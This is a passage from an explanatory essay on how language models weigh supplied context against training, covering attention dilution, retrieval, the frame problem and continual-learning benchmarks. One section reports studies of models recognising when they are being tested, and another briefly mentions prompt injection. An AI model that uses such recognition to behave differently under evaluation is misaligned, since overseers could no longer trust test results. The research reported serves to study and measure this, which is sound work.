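| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

In the second row, the extra sentence uses "letter" for an animal, which suggests the opposite of the instruction, and the model behaved much as if it had been given that opposite instruction. The third row is more surprising because "The mouse eats crumbs" is ordinary English and doesn't break the rule (an animal can have two names), yet adding it made the model prefer "mouse" again. The pattern was similar when the researchers reworded the instruction in four ways and repeated the test on 56 of the pairs.

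Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that both competing signals are in the prompt, so this is not a standard knowledge conflict. The weights supply only the default that the instruction is meant to replace. But the experiment shows that a model can apply a new rule correctly at first and stop applying it a sentence later. A shop that tests its assistant by giving it the new policy and asking a single question could easily miss this.

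It is less clear that the model made a mistake, because people also revise instructions in light of what comes next. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's example, someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. A listener would reasonably suspect that the speaker no longer wants tea. The researchers also acknowledge that the instruction is about how to interpret a word, while the test measures which word the model produces. Somebody who agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" might still write "mouse" in their own sentences.

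The study tested one fairly small model on 30 English words, and the model answered immediately, without reasoning first. A model that first wrote down the rule and checked the sentence against it might do better. The result is good evidence that a stated rule is not always the strongest influence in a prompt, but it is weak evidence about how often current commercial models would fail to follow such a rule.

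### When the supplied text is wrong

A model should not always put the context first. Doing so would work well in most of CL-bench, because the documents are correct by design and a model that declines to answer for lack of information is always wrong. But if a shop's returns assistant did so, a customer could get a refund by falsely claiming that the shop now accepts returns for 90 days.

The drone operator's request shows the same danger. The name of the override function was also in the context window, and the right response was to disbelieve it. Goworek and Dubossarsky connect their findings with research on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data, such as a web page. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in such text. Even without an attacker, some of the text in a context window is outdated or irrelevant to the question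 (see the next section).

How far a piece of text should change a model's answer depends on how likely the text would be to appear if its content were false. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before × p(text | true) / p(text | false).

This example again uses the invented prior of 1% for the 14-day limit, and supposes that the shop's own instructions contain a line giving that limit. If the limit is 14 days, the line is almost certain to be there. If it isn't, the line could be there only through a staff mistake, with a probability of perhaps 1 in 100,000. Reading the line therefore raises the probability of the 14-day limit from 1% to 99.9%, so the old belief should make practically no difference.

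Now suppose a customer with a 40-day-old jacket writes that a member of staff promised her an exception. Perhaps 1 in 50 such customers has had a promise, and all of them mention it, but so do 1 in 10 of the others. The probability that she is telling the truth is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17.

The assistant should look for a record of the promise or ask the staff, rather than refund her or treat her as a liar.

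The shop also has the authority to set its limit by announcing it, whereas the customer can only report a promise, and that report may be false. A model therefore has to consider who wrote a text and what that person is entitled to decide. It should follow an invented definition as it would the shop's rule, but only until the task ends. For example, after deciding a case under fictional law, it shouldn't apply that law to the next user's real dispute.

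Tencent's *Hy3* describes a similar ideal for one of the company's own models. It includes "answer when grounded, state when evidence is missing", and the model should not mix up its sources or invent data. After Tencent trained the model with this in mind, the rate of invented claims in its internal tests fell from 12.5% to 5.4%. This ideal covers contexts that contain too little information, but it needs an addition for contexts that conflict with training. In those cases, the model should follow a statement from somebody entitled to make it, however strongly training points the other way, and should treat other statements as evidence to weigh.

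A test of this behaviour needs to include both the shop's real changes of policy and customers' false claims about the policy. An assistant that followed 95% of the real changes would look excellent if tested only on those. But if it also followed 95% of the false claims, it would be responding to the presence of a sentence, regardless of the situation it came from.

Sometimes the old and new information are both right. Suppose the customer who bought a jacket on 16 August pastes in her confirmation email, which gives her 30 days to return it. The email is good evidence of what the shop promised her, but it is no reason to accept jackets bought in September and returned after 20 days. Because the email contradicts the line in the instructions, agrees with the assistant's training and comes from the customer, a model might wrongly reject it as a mistake or go back to the old rule for everyone.

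## Finding what matters in long contexts and retrieved documents

An assistant with both the customer's August email and the new 14-day rule in its context window must work out which is relevant to the question it is answering. In a real shop, it would also have product descriptions, delivery notes and old conversations to sort through. Hubert Dreyfus and the philosopher Jerry Fodor both doubted that a computer could work out what is relevant in general, because almost anything can turn out to be. Their worry is called the frame problem.

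### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how a program that reasons in logic could describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged, such as a chair's colour when someone moves the chair. With M actions and N properties, a programmer would have to write almost M × N statements about what stays the same.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have since more or less solved this technical problem. Philosophers took from it the much wider question of how anyone can tell what is relevant without examining everything they know. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the two problems only superficially related.

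The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and then has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved and the temperature of the room hasn't changed, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that ignored everything unconnected with its goal would lose track of the spoon. What counts as relevant also depends on the task. It matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. But the robot can recognise its task only from the relevant features of a wider situation. This is the circularity in Dreyfus's baseball example, which he also called a "regress of contexts".

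In a letter to The New York Review of Books in 1974, Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "The book is in the pen". Readers use what they know about the sizes of books and pens to conclude that the pen is a playpen. In a James Bond film, though, the book might well be in a fountain pen, so how readers should use the facts about size depends on the situation. Dreyfus concluded that "everything that human beings know is potentially relevant" to understanding some sentence. Draughts is easy for a computer by comparison, because the colour and position of the pieces matter but their temperature never does.

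Dreyfus was answering a review by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who replied that he still saw no good reason why a machine couldn't have a fragment of human intelligence. Much of Dreyfus's case relied on the unity of human culture, and Williams asked how it would apply to simpler animals, which also behave intelligently. His reply is fair when applied to a returns assistant, which doesn't need to understand Bond films. But customers can mention almost anything when discussing a jacket, including a postal strike, a bereavement or an allergy to the lining.

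### Fodor's argument

Fodor made the most careful version of the argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). His target was the theory that thinking is computation on sentence-like symbols, in which each step depends only on a symbol's form (its parts and their arrangement). Ludwig and Schneider quote his main example in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (2008). The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you intend to sail to Chicago, but not if you intend to drive. The thought has the same form in both cases, so its form alone cannot determine how much it matters. Its importance depends on your other beliefs and plans, potentially all of them.

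Ludwig and Schneider identify two problems. The first is whether computation on fixed forms could be sensitive to a whole set of beliefs. They argue that it could, because a fixed contribution can have different results in different settings. For example, adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text always adds three words, but whether the new total is odd or even depends on the text. The second problem is time. If any belief may be relevant to any other, a machine seems to need to check them all before it can act. Ludwig and Schneider regard this as a practical puzzle that is unsolved but has not been proved insoluble.

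Fodor thought that shortcuts would not avoid this problem, because choosing a shortcut raises it again. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, quotes Fodor's example of somebody who follows the advice of a man called Jones on whether to invest in potato futures. How much to trust Jones depends on everything the investor believes about him, so the shortcut leaves the investor with just as much to consider. Pinker replies that real investors are much less careful than this. They listen to their brothers-in-law and to confident strangers on the telephone, and they often lose money. He adds that Fodor's more impressive examples come from the history of science, where thousands of people took centuries to find the relevant connections.

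Wilson (2004) argues in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* that standards of rationality may refer to the simplicity of a whole system of beliefs, but it doesn't follow that people's thinking meets those standards. Dreyfus believed that people use their familiarity with how things behave to work out what is relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he didn't explain how they do this. It is therefore fairer to require a machine to find relevant facts about as often as a person with the same material would, and unreasonable to require it to find all of them.

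### Attention as an answer

Fodor had a separate complaint about connectionism, the school that models the mind with neural networks. Pinker reports that he called it "simply hopeless" because its most popular models were ill-equipped to represent the logical structure of a thought. For example, if a network had one unit each for "shop", "customer" and "owes", the same three units would be active for "the shop owes the customer" and "the customer owes the shop". A network that couldn't tell these thoughts apart could hardly work out which one mattered to a refund.

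Pinker agreed about those models but pointed to others, such as constraint-satisfaction networks, in which each unit represents a possible fact. Each unit strengthens the units for compatible facts and weakens those for incompatible ones, so the network settles into a consistent set of these facts without any central plan.

Transformers don't have the weakness Fodor complained about, at least in this simple form. They use the order of the tokens, and attention mixes information between them, so the vector for "owes" can include who owes whom. Attention also gives the same words more or less importance depending on the context. Suppose a note about the wind competes with ten other notes that all score 0 (the scores here are invented). With the same network weights, the same note scores 4 and gets 85% of the attention if the user plans to sail, but scores 0 and gets 9% if the user plans to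 drive.

The note's share also depends on every competing note. Fodor accepted that a computer could respond to a whole body of beliefs if it processed them all at once, but he thought the amount of material would be absurdly large. Standard attention processes everything in the context window. For an input of n tokens, each attention head makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model doesn't need to search what it learned in training, because an ordinary network uses every weight to compute every token.

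Transformers examine everything in the window, and modern chips make this fast enough to be useful. This is a good answer to the worry about time, but it doesn't solve the puzzle of how to find what is relevant without examining everything. The attention scores also may not pick out the right things, and doing so gets harder as the window fills up.

### Why a longer input makes the right line harder to find

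Suppose that one token contains the answer and scores s + 5, while the other n − 1 tokens in the window all score s. Softmax gives the important token a share of

e^(s+5) / [e^(s+5) + (n − 1)e^s] = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1).

Since e⁵ is about 148.4, the share is 148.4/247.4, or 60%, when n is 100. When n is 10,000, it is 148.4/10,147.4, or 1.5%. The share falls because there are a hundred times as many tokens, even though this token matches as well as before.

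To keep a share of p, the token needs a lead of ln[(n − 1)p/(1 − p)] over the others.

| Tokens in the window | Share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a 60% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 14.2 |

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues call this effect score dilution in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025; ICLR 2026). They prove that if m other tokens score within Δ of the important token, its share of the attention is at most 1/(1 + me^(−Δ)). To guarantee a fixed share in the worst case, the important token's lead in score has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

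Logarithms grow slowly, so the last column of the table is less alarming than the middle one. Training can teach a network to produce larger leads, though it has little reason to do so if long inputs are rare in training. The calculation also assumes that every other token is an equally strong competitor. Suppose instead that 99 of them trail by 5 and the other 9,900 trail by 12. The important token's share is then

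1 / (1 + 99e⁻⁵ + 9,900e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.58,

almost the same as with 100 tokens. Length in itself does little harm here; most of the damage comes from text that resembles the answer. For the returns assistant, 50 pages about the care of wool should be fairly harmless, while five superseded returns policies could be a serious problem.

A 1.5% share of attention in one head doesn't mean a 1.5% chance of a correct answer, because a model has many heads and layers, and some may find the line that others miss.

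### How accuracy falls

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with two tasks in which the important line stayed the same while the text around it grew. In one, the model read a log of bank transfers with a single error, such as a payment applied twice, and had to name the kind of error and the transaction. In the other, it had to find a one-line bug that the researchers had put into a large body of real code. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, which reasoned before it answered. The last column gives the share of attention on the error, averaged over all heads and layers.

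| Task | Input tokens | Accuracy | Attention on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank log | 512 | 36% | 46% |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 6% | 22% |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 1% | 4% |
| Code | 512 | 50% | 64% |
| Code | 2,050 | 22% | 38% |
| Code | 10,000 | 10% | 12% |

Accuracy and attention fell together, as the theory predicts, but dilution may not explain the whole decline in accuracy. Nothing marks the faulty transaction, so the model has to check the arithmetic on every line, and a longer log has more lines. The limit on reasoning length also stayed fixed as the inputs grew, which left the model fewer words for each transaction.

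Extra reasoning helped with short inputs but made little difference with long ones. Bansal and colleagues prove that a word the model writes while reasoning can carry no more of the important token's information than the share of attention it places on that token, so writing more words doesn't help unless one of them first places enough attention on the right line. In practice, one might. If the returns assistant writes "check whether the return period has changed", the model has a better question to match against the shop's notices when it generates the next tokens.

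These are small models, and 10,000 tokens is only 1% of the largest commercial context windows, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Those models still fail about half of the tasks in HANDBOOK.md, but they may be misapplying the company's rules rather than missing them. Liu and colleagues had already described the weakness in a 2024 paper. They called it "lost in the middle" because the models of the time used facts at the beginning or end of an input better than facts in the middle.

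### Adjusting the queries

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is a kind of test-time training. The model processes the long input once and stores every token's key and value. It is then trained to predict the next tokens in short passages picked at random from the input, with updates only to the weights that produce the queries. The keys and values stay the same, so the model doesn't have to process the whole input again. Most of the experiments used 32 updates on passages of 128 tokens, which took about as much computation as generating 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

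If the loss were the negative logarithm of the important token's share, a step of gradient descent would change the query q by

Δq = (η/√d)(k\* − μ),

where k\* is the important token's key, μ is the average of all the keys weighted by attention, d is the length of the key vectors and η sets the step size. The query moves towards the right key and away from the crowd. The step is largest when k\* and μ are far apart, which is typical when attention is spread thinly.

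This proof is slightly too favorable to the method, because the updates don't use any information about which token is important. They train the model to predict random passages, in the hope that queries that work better for that task will also work better for the user's question.

The experiments suggest that they often do. At the longest inputs, accuracy rose from 1% to 8.4% on the bank logs and from 10% to 20.2% on the code, and attention on the error also rose. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 percentage points on subsets of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on subsets of ZeroScrolls, two established collections of long-context tasks. Its score on questions about long dialogues was 20.5% when it answered directly, 30.8% when it reasoned first and 43.6% with the updated queries. Gains were small for summaries, where finding one particular line matters less. With only 512 tokens, the method did worse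 than ordinary reasoning.

Using this remedy is a concession to the old objection because it changes the network's weights during use. A network with fixed weights would need better training or a shorter input to get the same benefit.

### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval shortens the input by choosing what goes into it. A shop with thousands of documents might use a system that works like this:

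1. Software splits the documents into passages of a few hundred words.
2. A separate network turns each passage into a vector, called an embedding. Its training has taught it to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. When a customer asks a question, the same network embeds the question, and the software searches for the passages whose vectors are closest to it.
4. The software inserts the best few passages into the language model's context window, along with the question.
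5. The language model answers.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I still send back the jacket I bought on the 10th?" The old policy reads, "Customers may return jackets and other clothing within 30 days", and its similarity to the question is, say, 0.8. A page about exchanging jackets for another size has 0.6. The new rule is in a notice that reads, "From 1 September, the period in section 4 is 14 days". It mentions neither jackets nor returns, so its similarity is only 0.3. If the software inserts the two most similar passages, the model will receive the 30-day policy but not the notice that replaced it.

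The search has to select relevant passages before the language model has read any of the documents. The embedding network processed the shop's notice before the customer asked her question, so it had to compress the notice into one vector that would serve for every possible question. A poor match in the context window still gets some attention, and later layers can look again with a better query, but a passage that narrowly misses the search cutoff never reaches the model. If that passage is the shop's notice, the model cannot use the change it announces, and the context window may contain no sign that a passage is missing.

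Inserting 50 passages instead of two would probably include the notice. But the search picks passages that resemble the question, so it would also fill the window with near matches, which dilute attention the most. The shop can reduce both problems by deleting old policies or by attaching a title and date to each passage before embedding it.

In the argument over Fodor, Pinker offered search engines as proof that computers can respond to a whole body of information, because an engine indexes the web in advance and doesn't have to reread it for each query. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to this kind of example that an engine can instantly find every page with the words "banana" and "mandolin", but somebody has to realise that bananas and mandolins matter. Embeddings help with this problem because they can match a question with a passage that uses different words, but they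 don't fully solve it, as the notice about section 4 shows.

### Searching more than once

An agent is a model that can choose actions and see their results, so it can search again after reading something. It might find the 30-day policy first, see that it is section 4 of a document from 2024, and then search for "changes to section 4", which matches the notice much better than the customer's question did. The model can then judge relevance partly after reading, and use each result to improve the next query.

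Repeated searching helps most when the first results look incomplete. But the 30-day policy looks like a full answer, and an agent that accepts it as complete has no reason to keep searching. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An agent that always searched for one more amendment would never answer the customer, so it needs some sense of when an amendment is likely.

The shop could instruct the assistant to look for recent changes before every refund. This would be easy and would work well for return periods, but the good judgement would then be the designer's, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus complained. An assistant that decided for itself to check the policy's date would be better evidence against them.

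### A frame problem for 13 models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test directly whether language models can handle the frame problem. In the prompt, the model was a city guide with a list of ten facts, including an old café, a broken-down car, free ice cream at a shopping mall, delayed trains and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A user wanted to go to the library, and the model had to say which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. The prompt then added that a path near the café had closed and that the user also wanted to take a train to a museum.

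Thirteen models, counting two versions of one model separately, each answered the problem five times. Answers could earn up to 60 points, ten for each of six qualities such as selecting relevant information, adapting to the update and explaining clearly. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models, Microsoft's Phi-3, got 28.0, and the older Phi-1 got 0. Oka concludes that some commercial models may be becoming able to give meaningful and stable answers to the problem.

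GPT-4o, one of the models in the test, graded the answers. Oka numbered them to hide which model had written each one, and acknowledges that human graders should check the scores. No people took the test for comparison. The city had no map, so nobody could check whether a route was good, and a confident explanation could earn points for a route that didn't exist.

Even with perfect grading, a high score would show only that a model can separate relevant from irrelevant facts in a short list. Oka had reduced a city to ten facts, and the prompt told the model that it could ignore some of them. In an open situation, nobody supplies such a list or says that some facts can be ignored. The models also didn't have to revise a plan they had already made, because the update was in the same prompt as the original question.

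One of the ten facts was that the windows of a distant building had suddenly started flashing. GPT-4o sometimes treated this as important and sometimes dismissed it. The grader counted the variation as a weakness, but the lights could have meant a fire or a party, and a sensible guide might have wanted to find out.

A harder test would mention the collapsing building in only one of several hundred messages, most of them about other streets, and have a user ask for directions without mentioning danger. The tester would also need to run it without that message, because otherwise a model that always warned about collapsing buildings would pass.

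## Noticing a change that nobody announces

The models could read in Oka's prompt that the path near the café had closed. But when the shop's payment system starts rejecting refunds, nobody tells the returns assistant that the policy has changed, so it has to work that out from its failed actions. Premise 4, that a network will keep applying its old generalisation and cannot tell that it is now wrong, is strongest in cases like this.

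To cope with a hidden change, the assistant has to detect that something has changed, identify what it was, and drop the belief that is now out of date. It can do some of these without the others. If refunds fail on purchases 18, 21 and 26 days old and the assistant blames a fault in the payment system, it has detected a change but misidentified it. If it tells staff that the return period seems to be shorter and then promises the next customer 30 days, it has detected and identified the change but kept the old belief. All three failures can produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which ability was missing.

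### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems improve over a sequence of related problems. It has 301 problems in six sequences from different fields. Each sequence has a hidden structure, such as the layout of a database or an opponent's habits at poker, which a system can learn only from experience during the test.

A strong model might do well on every problem without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same problems, once with its history and once with a fresh start each time. The gain is the difference in average reward, divided by the room for improvement:

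gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without).

If a system averages 0.2 without its history and 0.6 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, was also the simplest, and it gained 25.4%. A memory system called ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each problem, gained only 8.6%. ACE ran on a different model, GPT-5.4, but that model gained 20.1% with only its history in the context window.

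These figures are averages over very different sequences. The last column below applies the formula to the published totals for Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history.

| Sequence | Problems | What changes along the way | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Which shop's data the system receives; the growth rates stay the same | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Tables and columns, halfway through | 25% |
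| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | How many are active; the full set stays the same | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 19 | The software project, after nine bugs | 23% |
| Estimating survival with a fictional disease | 20 | Each study's patients and variables; the disease stays the same | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's strategy, four times | 3% |

The largest gain by far is on furniture sales, where the underlying facts never change and a system can do well just by accumulating evidence. Something true becomes false without an announcement only in the database and poker sequences. The average of 25.4% therefore mostly reflects learning, and only to a small extent noticing change.

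In the poker sequence, the first opponent calls every bet and never bluffs. At hand 21 an aggressive player replaces it, and the system can discover this only from how the hands play out. Five of the 12 systems won less with their history than without it, possibly because the record of the first opponent misled them about the second. The worst case was Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad in place of its full history, which won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) with its notes and 317 without them. Poker results are noisy, but this difference is several times the standard error.

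### A database that changes after question 20

In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews in three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. It has to discover the layout for itself. The column names are abbreviations, such as "prc" for price, and electronics prices are in cents while the others are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

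1 − (queries used / 15),

so a correct answer after three queries earns 0.8. An agent that remembers which table and column record verified purchases of electronics can answer a question about them after one query. Without that memory, it would need two or three.

After question 20, the researchers alter the database without telling the agent. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one. They add a column for verified purchases of office products and fill in only 70% of it. For musical instruments, they split review dates into year and month columns and delete 30% of the original dates. They also rename the table of product attributes, remove some of its rows and add a replacement.

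Some changes of this kind are much easier to detect than others. If a query names a table that no longer exists, the database returns an error. But the old electronics prices are still where they were, so a query for them runs normally and returns figures that were correct a few questions earlier. To find the new prices, the agent has to list the columns again, and its only reason to do so may be feedback that an answer was wrong. The deleted dates don't cause an error either. They make a count of one year's reviews too low, and the agent can't tell this from the number alone.

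Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, performed best on this sequence, running Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 0.55 per question with its history and about 0.2 without it, a gain of 44%, compared with 7% for ACE.

However, these totals combine the questions before and after the migration. Claude Code's gain would have been 44% whether it averaged 0.55 in both halves or 0.9 before the migration and 0.2 after it, which is no better than starting afresh. The second pattern is unlikely to be exactly right, because an agent needs several questions to learn the layout, but an agent could have a good overall gain and still completely fail to adapt.

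Asawa and colleagues partly address this by separating the gain on the first problem after each change from the gain on the rest. For ACE, and for GPT-5.4 with its plain history, the first gain averaged close to zero across the six sequences, so what these systems had learned before a change barely helped them immediately after it. In the database sequence, though, this measure depends almost entirely on question 21, so it gives little information about how long an agent kept using old prices.

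### Clinging and overreacting

Asawa and colleagues report that systems were often "rigid in early, incorrect beliefs" and had trouble revising them even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Premise 4 predicts this failure. They don't say how often it happened, and they describe only other kinds of failure in detail.

One of these is close to the opposite, with an agent responding to a change that had not happened. In the sales sequence, the agent scored 0.945 and concluded that its forecasts for New York had been too high. It therefore predicted that yearly sales of a king-size bed frame there would stay at about 228 for five years. Its next score was almost the same, 0.936, but this time it concluded that its forecasts had been too low. The new forecast began at 321 and rose by 16% a year to 580. The growth rates behind the data had not changed, so the agent had twice mistaken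 ordinary error for evidence that its forecasts needed revising.

In the survival sequence, an agent reached its fifteenth study and found that the data lacked the variables it needed for 28 of the 36 groups of patients. Although it had seen those variables in earlier studies, it decided that the 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same three survival figures. It scored 0.005, when the average maximum was 0.162. The agent correctly detected that this study was different but misjudged which of its earlier findings still applied.

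These cases make it hard to attribute the failures solely to giving old evidence too much weight. A system that gave it less weight would probably do better after the database migration but worse on furniture sales. The right weight depends on whether anything has changed, which is what the system has to detect.

All of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the best. The newest that Asawa and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, from March and April 2026. A later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists the same 12 systems, with slightly revised gains of 24.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7.7% for ACE. It doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, although the company ranks all three on other benchmarks. It also has no systems that update their weights during use and no human scores, though Snorkel AI is working on some human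 scores.

### Games without instructions

Newer models have made enormous progress on a related test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and their later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

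If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so people can solve all the games, though not everyone can solve each one.

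In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The scoring is harsh, but a model that took five times as many actions as a human to finish every level would still have scored 4%, so the models of the time must have failed most levels outright.

Some of this failure was probably due to the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level of all five. The imitations weren't exact, and the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores. In another game from *DiG-bench*, Gemini finished seven of eight levels when given the rules, but only two without them. One game is weak evidence, but the comparison separates the difficulty of inferring rules from the difficulty of using them.

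ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, found a clear example of a model clinging to a false theory among 160 recorded games. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. This success was partly luck, but it made the theory look correct. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

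Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, from July, attributes one jump to how its model was set up. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and summarises long histories.

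For models from November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't label the setups, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to that model's score on the adapted setup, so the other scores may well come from adapted setups too.

These results show that a network can efficiently discover the rules of an unfamiliar situation from the consequences of its own actions. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. Its weights were the same in both setups, so much of its failure on the standard one must have come from not carrying information forward, rather than from an inability to infer rules.

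But we can learn very little from the results about how models handle rules that change midway. ARC Prize notes that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". A later level may add a new mechanism, but anything the player has correctly learned about the old ones remains useful. A model therefore has to give up its own mistakes, which Opus 4.7 failed to do, but not a belief that used to be true. It is also clear at the start of each game that the rules have to be discovered, which gives the model a good reason to explore, whereas the returns assistant starts with a rule that has worked for two years.

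With a small alteration, the games would test whether a model notices an unannounced change. In half of the runs, the tester could swap the functions of two keys between the fourth and fifth levels and count how many actions the model took before it stopped relying on the old functions. The other runs, with no swap, would show how often the model suspected a change that hadn't happened.

### Recognising a test

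Outside games, models can also infer facts about how they are being used, such as whether a conversation is a test by researchers or a real request from a user. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, covering chats and longer tasks in which a model acts as an agent. They showed the records to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the output would help an end user or go to an evaluator for scoring. Because different questions suited different models, they used a fifth of the records to choose up to five questions for each model.

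Li and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. They also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best of the nine models in that study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks.

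AUROC measures only whether tests rank above real conversations, so a model can score high and still mistake many real conversations for tests. In one part of the study, six models judged material from real coding sessions, and they classified it as a test in about half of their answers. Which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in their judgements, even though it has no bearing on whether a conversation is real.

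The models were also answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. Evidence about unprompted recognition is more mixed. Apollo Research found in 2025 that, in one set of safety tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in up to a third of runs that this might be a test, while models that don't reason before answering did so less than 1% of the time. A model may also register a difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of six models. Each classifier could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

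### Working out the date

A model's weights cannot contain today's date, but the model may still behave as if a particular year were the current one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two ways. One took the opening "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next word with those of "is", "are" and "will". The test was repeated with other years to find where a model switches from the past tense to the present or future. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the switch came within 0.85 years, on average, of the date when the training data ended.

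The other method was to ask the model. OLMo2, an open model whose training data ended in 2023, gave inconsistent answers after pretraining. After further training on example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten versions of the question.

The end of the training data is a poor guess for the present date, because people use a model only after its training is over, and often for a year or more. A somewhat later date is a better guess, and clues in the context window can improve it further. If a customer's receipt is dated 10 September 2026, for example, the conversation is unlikely to be taking place in 2025. The experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues measure a model's default year, not its ability to use such clues.

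They also tried stating a different year in the prompt. Across 351 target years, the models gave the stated year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but the year at which their verbs changed tense moved to match only 1.7% of the time. A model can say that it is 2030 and still write about 2027 in the future tense. Most of the models were small, so larger ones may be more consistent. But the result suggests that the third ability, dropping an outdated belief, is more complicated than replacing one fact with another. A model may have learned the same belief in several forms, and new information may change only one of them.

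### When old evidence outweighs new

The claim that a network cannot tell when its rule is wrong is too strong. A model with fixed weights can work out the rules of a strange game, or distinguish tests from real conversations much better than chance. In both cases, though, something prompted the model to look. It started the game without rules, and the researchers asked it whether the conversation was a test. A more defensible version of premise 4 is that a network whose rule has been working may not look for signs that the rule has stopped working.

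A long history can make this worse. Suppose the assistant's context window contains 40 refunds from August, all for purchases between 15 and 30 days old, followed by three rejections from September for similar purchases. If it averages over all 43 cases, it will give the next refund request a 40/43, or 93%, chance of success. It would need to see 40 rejections in total to bring this down to 50%.

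The average is misleading because the August refunds are no evidence about whether the rule changed in September. They would have succeeded either way. A better method compares two explanations of the rejections alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that the policy has recently changed. If it has, 95% of these refunds will fail. If it hasn't, 5% will fail for unrelated reasons. After n rejections in a row,

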